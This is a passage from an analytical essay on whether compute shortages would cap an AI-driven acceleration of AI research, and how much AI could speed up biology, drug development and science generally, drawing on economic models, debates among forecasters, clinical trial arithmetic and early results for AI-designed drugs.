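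The last column matters because equal weights probably overstate labour's importance. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies goes on compute. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its weight. Raising compute's weight, α, from a half to two thirds cuts the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to less than 8. The weight makes almost as much difference as ρ, which most of the debate is about.

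### The case for a low ceiling

The intuitive argument is that a shortage would hold research back because nobody can work out on paper which training methods succeed, so researchers have to run experiments. Better planning gets more out of each experiment, but once the experiments are as good as they can be, only more chips will help. Meanwhile, the easy ideas run out, and each new one takes more experiments to find.

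Researchers at Epoch AI made this more precise with evidence from other industries. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of six. Tom Davidson, who responds to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. Those values would limit the speed-up to about 2 times and about 100 times, respectively.

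Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but the argument applies them to changes of a thousandfold or more. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast if ρ is −1 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0. Few datasets could distinguish those figures, yet adding more labour can at most double the speed of progress if ρ is −1, while there is no limit if ρ is 0.

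The estimates also tend to measure the short run. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff has too few machines for them all, but over some years it can reorganise to use the extra people, so estimates over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Economists have mostly studied what happens when firms add workers, whereas AI systems doing research could also become cleverer and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. That speed-up, which involves no extra researchers, is slightly above the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate.

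Better methods can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train an equally capable model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models that capable. Researchers might also find improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts or better software around a finished model. A shortage of compute for large experiments would hold AI research back less if this other work could continue.

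Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. That range assumes equal weights. If compute's weight is two thirds, a ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12. The range is also inferred from a judgement about the ceiling, so the formula adds no independent support for that judgement. The point about extrapolation is a reason to doubt any confident figure, including a high one.

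### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt compares three imaginary companies that have the same total compute but very different amounts of labour, rather than using a formula.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
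| Their quality | Median at a leading company | Similar to today's companies | Among the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI takes over its research and does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If cutting labour slows research that much, adding labour should speed it up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

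The argument's weak point is its assumption that adding and removing labour have symmetrical effects. Ignoring quality, SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. Under the CES formula with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, SlowCorp would make 57 times less progress than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp would make only 5 times more. Someone who believes there is a low limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress can therefore still agree that SlowCorp would be much slower.

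Greenblatt anticipates this with the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its harvest with 100 times less water but gain very little with 100 times more. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced, because the compute available for it has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and researchers are still useful. If people had been 50 times slower, researchers might also have looked at their backlog of experiments and wrongly concluded that thinking faster wouldn't help.

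### Running the formula backwards

In a comment on the forum copy of Davidson's post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Greenblatt applies the formula to a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than normal. Bob could set his labour at 1, choose a ρ of −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster. But today's companies already move far faster than Bob would. By the same method, a company whose only computer was an abacus could conclude that modern chips would be of little use.

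Bob is wrong to use equal weights, which suit a company that would gain about as much from 1% more compute as from 1% more labour. He has so little labour that more compute would be almost useless to him. With the right weights, his ceiling would be more than a thousand. Today's AI companies spend heavily on both chips and researchers, so roughly equal weights are a more reasonable assumption for them.

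The historical record is a stronger objection. Greenblatt estimates that since 2012 experiment compute has grown by a factor of about 100 million, and research labour by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the formula holds with a ρ of −0.4 and the inputs are balanced now, compute must have been very scarce relative to researchers in 2012, and adding 1% more researchers then would have sped up progress by less than 0.03%. That is hard to believe, because a few people's ideas transformed the field in that period.

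A commenter on the slow-corporations post replied that the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. Training runs have grown along with total compute, so companies can't run vastly more of these experiments than they could in 2012. The historical objection doesn't refute this version of the bottleneck argument, but the argument holds only if large experiments reveal things that small ones can't.

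### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on prices. If chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy many more chips per researcher. In symbols,

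ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If w/r doubles and companies respond by doubling their compute per researcher, σ is 1.

The first version, which counts raw compute, gave a σ of 2.58. That makes compute and labour good substitutes, with no ceiling on what extra labour could achieve. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. It gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

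The price of experiments fell in one version and rose in the other. A single calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending from wages to compute, as they would if compute could replace labor. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still devoted more of their budget to compute, so they probably can't do without such experiments.

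The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends on an input that never changes in the data. The one-third figure may also be wrong, since Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong constant would have little effect on the result, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort it.

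### Do small experiments predict large ones?

If a company can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size of its largest, it can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power it would have used for one. Companies already do this to some extent, trying ideas on small models and extrapolating from the results to decide how to train large ones. Greater automation would help most if AI researchers could keep making the necessary experiments smaller.

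Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, argues that the most valuable advances don't show up in small models. Josephson's team added improvements from past research to a version of the language model GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Three improvements that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Another, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no benefit in training at this size but became important in large models. Based on its reading of the literature, the team credited the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with reducing compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale.

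Later experiments support part of this. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those gains in small models and could account for less than a factor of 100. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. Transformers were about 8 times more efficient at a modest level of performance, 29 times at a higher one and, by extrapolation, about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models.

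Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold in this way. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Much of the gain that seems to come from better ideas may therefore also have required growing compute.

But an improvement that helps at large scale can still be visible at small scale. All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the transformer was clearly better even at that size. Its advantage grew steadily with size, so a researcher could have predicted a large gain without training a large model. This counts against Josephson's claim that discovering such advances takes a lot of compute, though not against the claim that they need a lot of compute to be useful.

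Small experiments misled researchers about the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured how performance improved with scale and recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models. Larger experiments showed in 2022 that the amount of text should grow just as fast. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models OpenAI had tested. At the scale of 2023's models, companies that followed the 2020 recommendation would have used about 3.7 times as much compute as they needed.

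Experiments on small models may reveal nothing about some abilities. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2. In such cases, even a very large number of AI researchers would still need models large enough to show the effect.

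Davidson's main historical argument is that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been enormous a few years ago. Both can be right if a useful experiment only has to be large enough for the model to show the ability being studied, however large the largest training run is. Automated researchers could then run many useful experiments in today's data centres, at least until they needed to study abilities that appear only in much larger models.

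Greenblatt suggests another way round the problem. AutomatedCorp could design its methods for a training run about 1,000 times smaller than the largest it could run, which would let it do many experiments at close to that size. It would give up the equivalent of about four years of progress in algorithms, but it might make that up quickly if its research were 20 times as fast.

### Getting more from each experiment

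The interviewees disagreed about how much experiments could be improved. One thought good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve on their choices. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a workforce that could identify them in advance would gain a lot. Several expected savings from constant monitoring, which would let a company stop a failing run early.

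Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one idea in ten works, a full test occupies a company's chips for 10 days, and a failure becomes obvious after 3 days. Suppose also that an AI system can predict results well enough to keep 70% of the good ideas and only 30% of the bad ones.

| Method | Days of chip time per successful idea | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test every idea in full | 100 | 1 |
| Stop failures early | 37 | 2.7 |
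| Predict results first | 49 | 2.1 |
| Do both | 22 | 4.6 |
| Predict perfectly | 10 | 10 |

Together, the two methods save less computing power than their separate gains suggest, because the predictor removes some of the failures that early stopping would have cut short. Even perfect prediction can't reduce the computing power needed by more than a factor of 10 here, since each success still needs one full test. To reduce it further, the company would have to make the tests smaller or find better ideas.

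AI systems have begun to help predict which research ideas will work. Chan and colleagues report that they sometimes do this better than human experts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic of decisions about what to do next in a research project. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better than the human researchers' choices 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is a real advantage, but it is still far from knowing the results in advance.

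Fixing bugs would mainly help small experiments, where researchers spend much of their time writing and correcting code and the runs use little computing power. Researchers usually remove most bugs before starting a large run. One interviewee also counted misunderstandings as bugs, such as running an experiment and then realising that it addressed the wrong question, and thought that avoiding those would save a great deal.

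Some delays would remain even with perfect planning. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. A company can keep improving a finished model in the meantime, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Three uses for the same chips

Forethought's scenario included extra chips for the 900-fold workforce, but a real company would have to take them from other uses. The company can't get many by cutting final training runs. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went on final runs for released models. Cancelling all of those runs would have left 11% more for experiments and other research. Final runs also took a low share at two smaller Chinese companies, about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

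AI workers are already using a growing share of research compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The fraction must have started below 1%, since it can't now exceed 100%. OpenAI presumably thinks these workers are more useful than the experiments they displace, at least so far.

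The Cobb-Douglas version of the formula gives a rough estimate of how much a company loses by moving chips from experiments to AI workers. Suppose AI does all the research labour and experiments have a weight of two thirds. The best division then gives one third of the chips to AI workers and two thirds to experiments. Losing a third of its experiment compute would by itself slow the company's research by about 24%, a modest loss if the workers multiply its labour hundreds of times. But companies publish almost no data on how they divide their chips, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves how they should divide them to future research.

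AI companies also need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Serving customers leaves fewer chips for research now, but the revenue pays for more later. One of Forethought's interviewees expected companies to put some of their AI workers on paid work for that reason.

Buying chips also takes time. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3 times a year. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and the stock would grow by only about 13% in that time. So the faster research gets, the more realistic it is to treat computing power as fixed.

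### How to find the ceiling

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well and using AI workers to make the experiment cheaper. They also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

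Asking about doubling would reveal little about the ceiling, because the formula predicts almost the same answer for very different values of ρ. A company could run a more informative test with AI labour by giving one team 100 times as much of it as another, and the same chips. With equal weights in the formula, the first team would progress about 2 times as fast as the second if ρ is −1, 4 times if it is −0.4, 6 times if it is −0.2 and 10 times if it is 0.

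## How much faster could medicine and the physical sciences go?

Money can't remove some delays in biology, such as waiting for mice to grow old, whereas an AI company short of computing power can buy more chips. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tried to work out how much such delays would matter if intelligence were plentiful. His forecast there of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 already allows for slow experiments and clinical trials. Some critics think he overestimates the effect of these delays, and others think he greatly underestimates it.

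### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory equipment. The 5 to 10 years begin when such AI exists, so slow progress before then isn't evidence against his forecast. He lists five factors that would limit what the AI could do, and thinks it could find ways round some of them over time.

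| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on earlier results | Learn from cell cultures what now takes live animals |
| Missing data | Physicists have too few measurements to choose between their theories of particles | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so nobody can predict it far ahead | Invent tools that control part of the system precisely |
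| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, governments | Improve the trial system, or make some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on a small number of discoveries, usually new ways to measure or alter living things. He estimates that about one is made each year and that together they drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, AI could pursue hundreds at once.

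CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems that better thinking could speed up discovery. Biologists first saw its repeated sequences in 1987, but they didn't report that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses until 2005, after laboratories had sequenced enough viral genomes to compare. The editing tool followed in 2012. Better thinking might have saved much of the seven years after 2005, but for much of the eighteen years before that, the necessary data didn't exist.

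Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow one another and each takes a minimum amount of time. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, since many lines of research could run in parallel.

### Ways round the limits

Some readers thought this far too cautious. They objected that Amodei writes as if AI would stay only slightly cleverer than the best scientists for a decade, even though it could help design much better successors. In a footnote, he says he expects AI to keep improving but thinks the benefits will shrink as other factors begin to limit progress. The critics doubt that anyone can be sure of that. They argue that AI could put more thought into avoiding one bottleneck than humanity has put into any subject, and that capable robots alone might make experiments ten times faster.

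This is a good reason not to treat any particular delay as permanent, but it is less useful for forecasting. Someone who expects an undiscovered shortcut in ageing research can't say whether it will save one year or thirty.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, makes a more precise argument for a century of technological progress in a decade. Because new ideas get harder to find as a field advances, the paper calculates that this tenfold pace would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches the human total, or about 10 million-fold in ten years. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the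 conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of 1,000.

That allowance is the weakest step, because more thought makes up for a shortage of experiments only to the extent that it can replace them. The manufacturing estimate implies a ceiling of just under sixfold for AI research. If the rest of science had the same ceiling, no allowance would be large enough unless laboratories grew too.

The paper replies that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, use simulations where they are good enough, and later build robots to run more tests. It also measures progress across all fields combined, so a surge in mathematics and computer science could count as a "century in a decade" even with no progress in medicine. It predicts that drug development will speed up less than most fields. Its conclusion could therefore be right even if Amodei's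 forecast for biology is wrong.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to compare fields. In this model a research project consists of many tasks, and AI does a share γ of them. A negative number θ describes the bottlenecks between tasks, which get tighter as θ falls. If AI became infinitely good at its share, and the laboratory moved its whole budget to the tasks that people still do, the model implies a speed-up, compared with people doing everything, of

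S = 1 / (1 − γ)^(1 + 1/|θ|)

With the tightest possible bottlenecks, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes the limit in Amdahl's law. Automating half the tasks doubles the pace, and a tenfold gain requires automating 90%. If θ is −1, automating half the tasks makes progress four times as fast, and a tenfold gain requires automating only 68%. But the formula assumes that money can speed up the remaining tasks. A laboratory can run more tests by hiring more technicians, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up to one year by spending more.

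### Laboratories, robots and colliders

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty argues that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Nearly all work in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and the standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, divides every 20 minutes. McCarty suggests switching to a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, or copying DNA without using cells, and estimates that this could save a day or two. Saving two days out of seven would make that step 1.4 times as fast.

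That is far less than tenfold, though more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States could benefit from such improvements. Cheaper materials would also help. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it stopped falling around 2020.

Automation has to cope with unexpected problems. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was interfering with one of its reactions. A robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish and recognise that it shouldn't be there.

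If AI can solve such problems, the number of robots could grow very quickly. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the physical work. Output would double roughly every year instead of every few decades. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about the same work, says this holds even under heavy regulation. At that rate, laboratory capacity could grow tenfold in a little over three years. But the estimate applies only once machines can do everything, including building more machines. Extra laboratories would also allow more experiments without speeding up biological processes such as cell division.

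In physics, building a single instrument can take longer than the entire period Amodei's forecast covers. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first circulated beams in 2008. AI might shorten the design work and avoid some mistakes, but crews would still have to install magnets along a 27-kilometre tunnel.

New materials are also slow to reach the market. When the American government launched its Materials Genome Initiative in 2011, it estimated that they usually took 10 to 20 years to go from discovery to sale. The automated catalyst search that reportedly took 5 weeks instead of 60 saved about a year. If the full process takes 15 years, saving a year makes it only about 1.08 times as fast. The rest of the time is spent testing how well the material lasts, learning to make it in bulk and persuading manufacturers to use it.

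### What institutions allow

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and organisations limit how fast AI can change the economy, and they expect its large economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and working practices around it.

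The need to keep people safe slows research further. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of testing could put only slightly more people at risk than the last. They think the harm to society from experiments on people puts a hard limit on how fast AI can gain knowledge in fields such as medicine, and that societies should keep that limit in place.

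The comparison with electricity suits hospitals better than drugs. A hospital may have to reorganise to benefit from diagnostic software, but a doctor can prescribe a new pill without any such change. Amodei notes that people generally use new medicines once regulators approve them. The argument about experiments is harder to answer, because the slowest part of developing a medicine is testing it on people.

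### Cutting five years to eighteen months

Suppose a drug takes 5 years from the choice of a biological target to the first human trial, then 7 years in trials and review. If AI cut the first part to 1.5 years, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.5, making the process 1.4 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time at all, the process would be only 1.7 times as fast.

AI could also choose better drugs to test. If 10% of the drugs that enter trials now win approval and AI raises this to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, though each trial would take just as long.

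| Change | Years per drug | Approvals per 100 candidates | Speed-up for one drug | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Faster discovery | 8.5 | 10 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Better candidates | 12 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 8.5 | 20 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Both, with trials and review cut to 1 year | 2.5 | 20 | 4.8 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the number of candidates entering trials stays the same. Faster discovery would let companies propose more, but each would still need money, doctors and patients for its trials.

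The length of trials matters most when each drug builds on what doctors learned from the last one. Three successive generations of drugs would take 36 years at the original pace, 25.5 with faster discovery, and 7.5 if trials and review also took just one year for each generation. Amodei thinks one year is possible for drugs that work very well. For treatments that need a few attempts in people, his estimate of 5 to 10 years therefore depends on much shorter trials.

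### How short can a trial be?

Amodei attributes much of the length of trials to weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need many patients to tell its effect from chance. A common approximation for the number needed in each of two groups is

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ measures how much the outcome varies between patients, and δ is the drug's average benefit. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual standard of evidence. It needs 256 patients in each group if the benefit is a quarter of σ, and 64 if it is half of σ.

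A drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many patients, but the trial still takes about 40% as long because the follow-up is the same length. If doctors recruit ten patients a month and follow the last one for a year, the larger trial takes about 63 months and the smaller one about 25.

Amodei uses Covid-19 vaccines as an example of how fast trials can go. By his count they were approved in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 43,000 volunteers while the virus was spreading rapidly, so 170 of them caught Covid within a few months, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. A drug that slows ageing might work just as well, but its benefits would take much longer to appear. To test it quickly, researchers would need a measurement, perhaps from a blood test, that reliably predicts how long people will live.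 Amodei accepts that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

Safety also sets a minimum size for trials. A trial has to give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, however well the drug works. Regulators can accept less evidence for a drug that treats a fatal disease and watch for rare harms after approval, but they have good reason not to do this for a pill that millions of healthy people might take.

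### What AI-designed drugs have shown

Rentosertib is one of the best tests so far, because AI helped to choose both the molecule and its target. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. The drug blocks TNIK, a protein involved in scarring. The company's researchers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, gives the usual time as 3 to 5 years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution about the 18 months and the $150,000 cost reported with it, because both figures come from the industry.

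Insilico first tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people (a Phase I trial), then looked for early signs of benefit in patients (a Phase IIa trial). In the second trial, the company divided 71 patients in China about equally between three doses and a placebo for 12 weeks (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports similar rates of side effects in all four groups. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

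The difference of about 119 millilitres would be valuable if it lasted, but each group had only about 18 patients. The trial's report in *Nature Medicine* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. These imply an interval for the difference from slightly below zero to roughly 245, so the benefit could still be due to chance.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that a Phase III trial, the large trial regulators normally require before approval, had begun for rentosertib, its AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* had reported a year earlier that the company would skip Phase IIb in China, an intermediate trial that usually helps to settle the dose. Skipping it saves time but increases the risk of an expensive failure. Proffitt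 (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes the company's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that rentosertib would be the first drug of its kind if it beats standard treatment and changes the course of the disease.

Rentosertib's history is similar to the arithmetic above. Insilico spent 18 months on discovery, named its candidate in early 2021, and took more than five more years to reach Phase III, for a total of almost seven years. If discovery had taken the usual 3 to 5 years, the total would have been about 8.5 to 10.5. So if the company's figures are right, AI got the drug to Phase III 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

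An earlier and more famous timeline is less reliable. In 2019 Insilico and its partners announced that AI had designed inhibitors of another protein, DDR1, in 21 days, and that the team had tested them within 46 days. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes criticism that the team relied on a lot of existing knowledge about what binds to DDR1, and that the timeline left out the work of developing the model.

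*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reviews results from across the field. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded, well above the historical rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. If both rates held, the share of candidates that get through every phase would nearly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%. That would match the doubling in the worked example, but with only ten Phase II trials, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

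The pattern makes sense because Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, which chemists can increasingly predict. Phase II tests whether the target matters in the disease, and models of cells are still poor at predicting that. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed to show a benefit in 2023. In 2025, Recursion dropped its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after longer treatment didn't confirm early signs of improvement.

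Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Its designers used physical simulations of how tightly each candidate would bind, along with machine learning, so whether it counts as "AI-designed" depends on the definition. Biologists had already established that its target, TYK2, was a good one for psoriasis. The pill is therefore a success for computation in chemistry, where simulation is strongest, but provides little evidence about AI's ability to find new targets.

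### Simulated evidence for regulators

Regulators already accept simulations in place of some experiments. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed to let developers of automated insulin pumps test their control software on a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes instead of on animals. Drug companies also use models of how the body absorbs and breaks down medicines to predict how two drugs will interact, so they can avoid running a separate trial for each combination.

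Animal testing may shrink next. Congress removed the legal requirement for it in 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase it out for antibody drugs and some others, replacing it with computer models of toxicity and lab-grown human cells. But this would shorten the stage before human trials, and in the worked example, saving a whole year there would speed up drug development by a factor of only 1.09.

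Simulated patients could shorten the trials themselves, and the European Medicines Agency has taken a small step in that direction. In 2022 it endorsed a method from the company Unlearn.AI, in which a model trained on earlier patients predicts how each participant would fare on the placebo. The trial still has a real placebo group, but it needs fewer patients because the predictions explain some of the variation between them. The required number is multiplied by 1 − R², where R is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, and 0.7 reduces it by about half.

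The method is acceptable partly because random assignment keeps the comparison between drug and placebo fair even if the prediction is useless. A useless prediction only means that the trial needs as many patients as usual. If a company simulated the treated patients as well, an error in the model could make a useless drug look effective. A model has no earlier patient data from which to learn the effects of a drug with a new mechanism, so regulators have good reason to keep asking for real treated patients.

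### Has science as a whole sped up?

AlphaFold saved biology as a whole far less than a billion years of work, because nobody would ever have measured most of the proteins whose structures it predicted. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described those predictions as a billion years of doctoral research done in one year, which assumes that people would otherwise have measured all of the proteins. Blekhman, who quotes him, compares such claims to the productivity paradox of the 1980s, when companies everywhere bought computers but economists could not find the gains in national statistics.

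Progress per researcher was already falling before AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate that research produces divided by the number of researchers it takes, adjusted for their cost. In the American economy, research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

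On that trend, a one-off doubling of research effort from AI would double the pace at first, but the gain would disappear after about 13 years unless AI kept improving. AI's effect also depends on why research productivity fell. One possible cause is what Jones calls the "burden of knowledge", in which each researcher can master a shrinking share of what humanity knows. AI that can read everything might relieve it. But if productivity fell because universities reward people for publishing a lot, AI could make things worse. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI makes papers easier to produce without making breakthroughs easier. In earlier work, they found that errors in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers.

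*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., *Nature*, 2026) provides the broadest evidence so far. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published about 3 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.8 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was also associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement by scientists with one another's work.

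These are correlations, as *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out. Productive, well-funded groups may adopt AI first, so the threefold difference is probably much larger than AI's own effect. The narrowing is small, and it could be useful if scientists are moving to better questions. Less encouragingly, AI may instead be drawing them towards heavily studied subjects, because it works best where data are plentiful. The study also covers decades of older machine-learning tools, so it can't show the effects of the much more capable systems of 2026.

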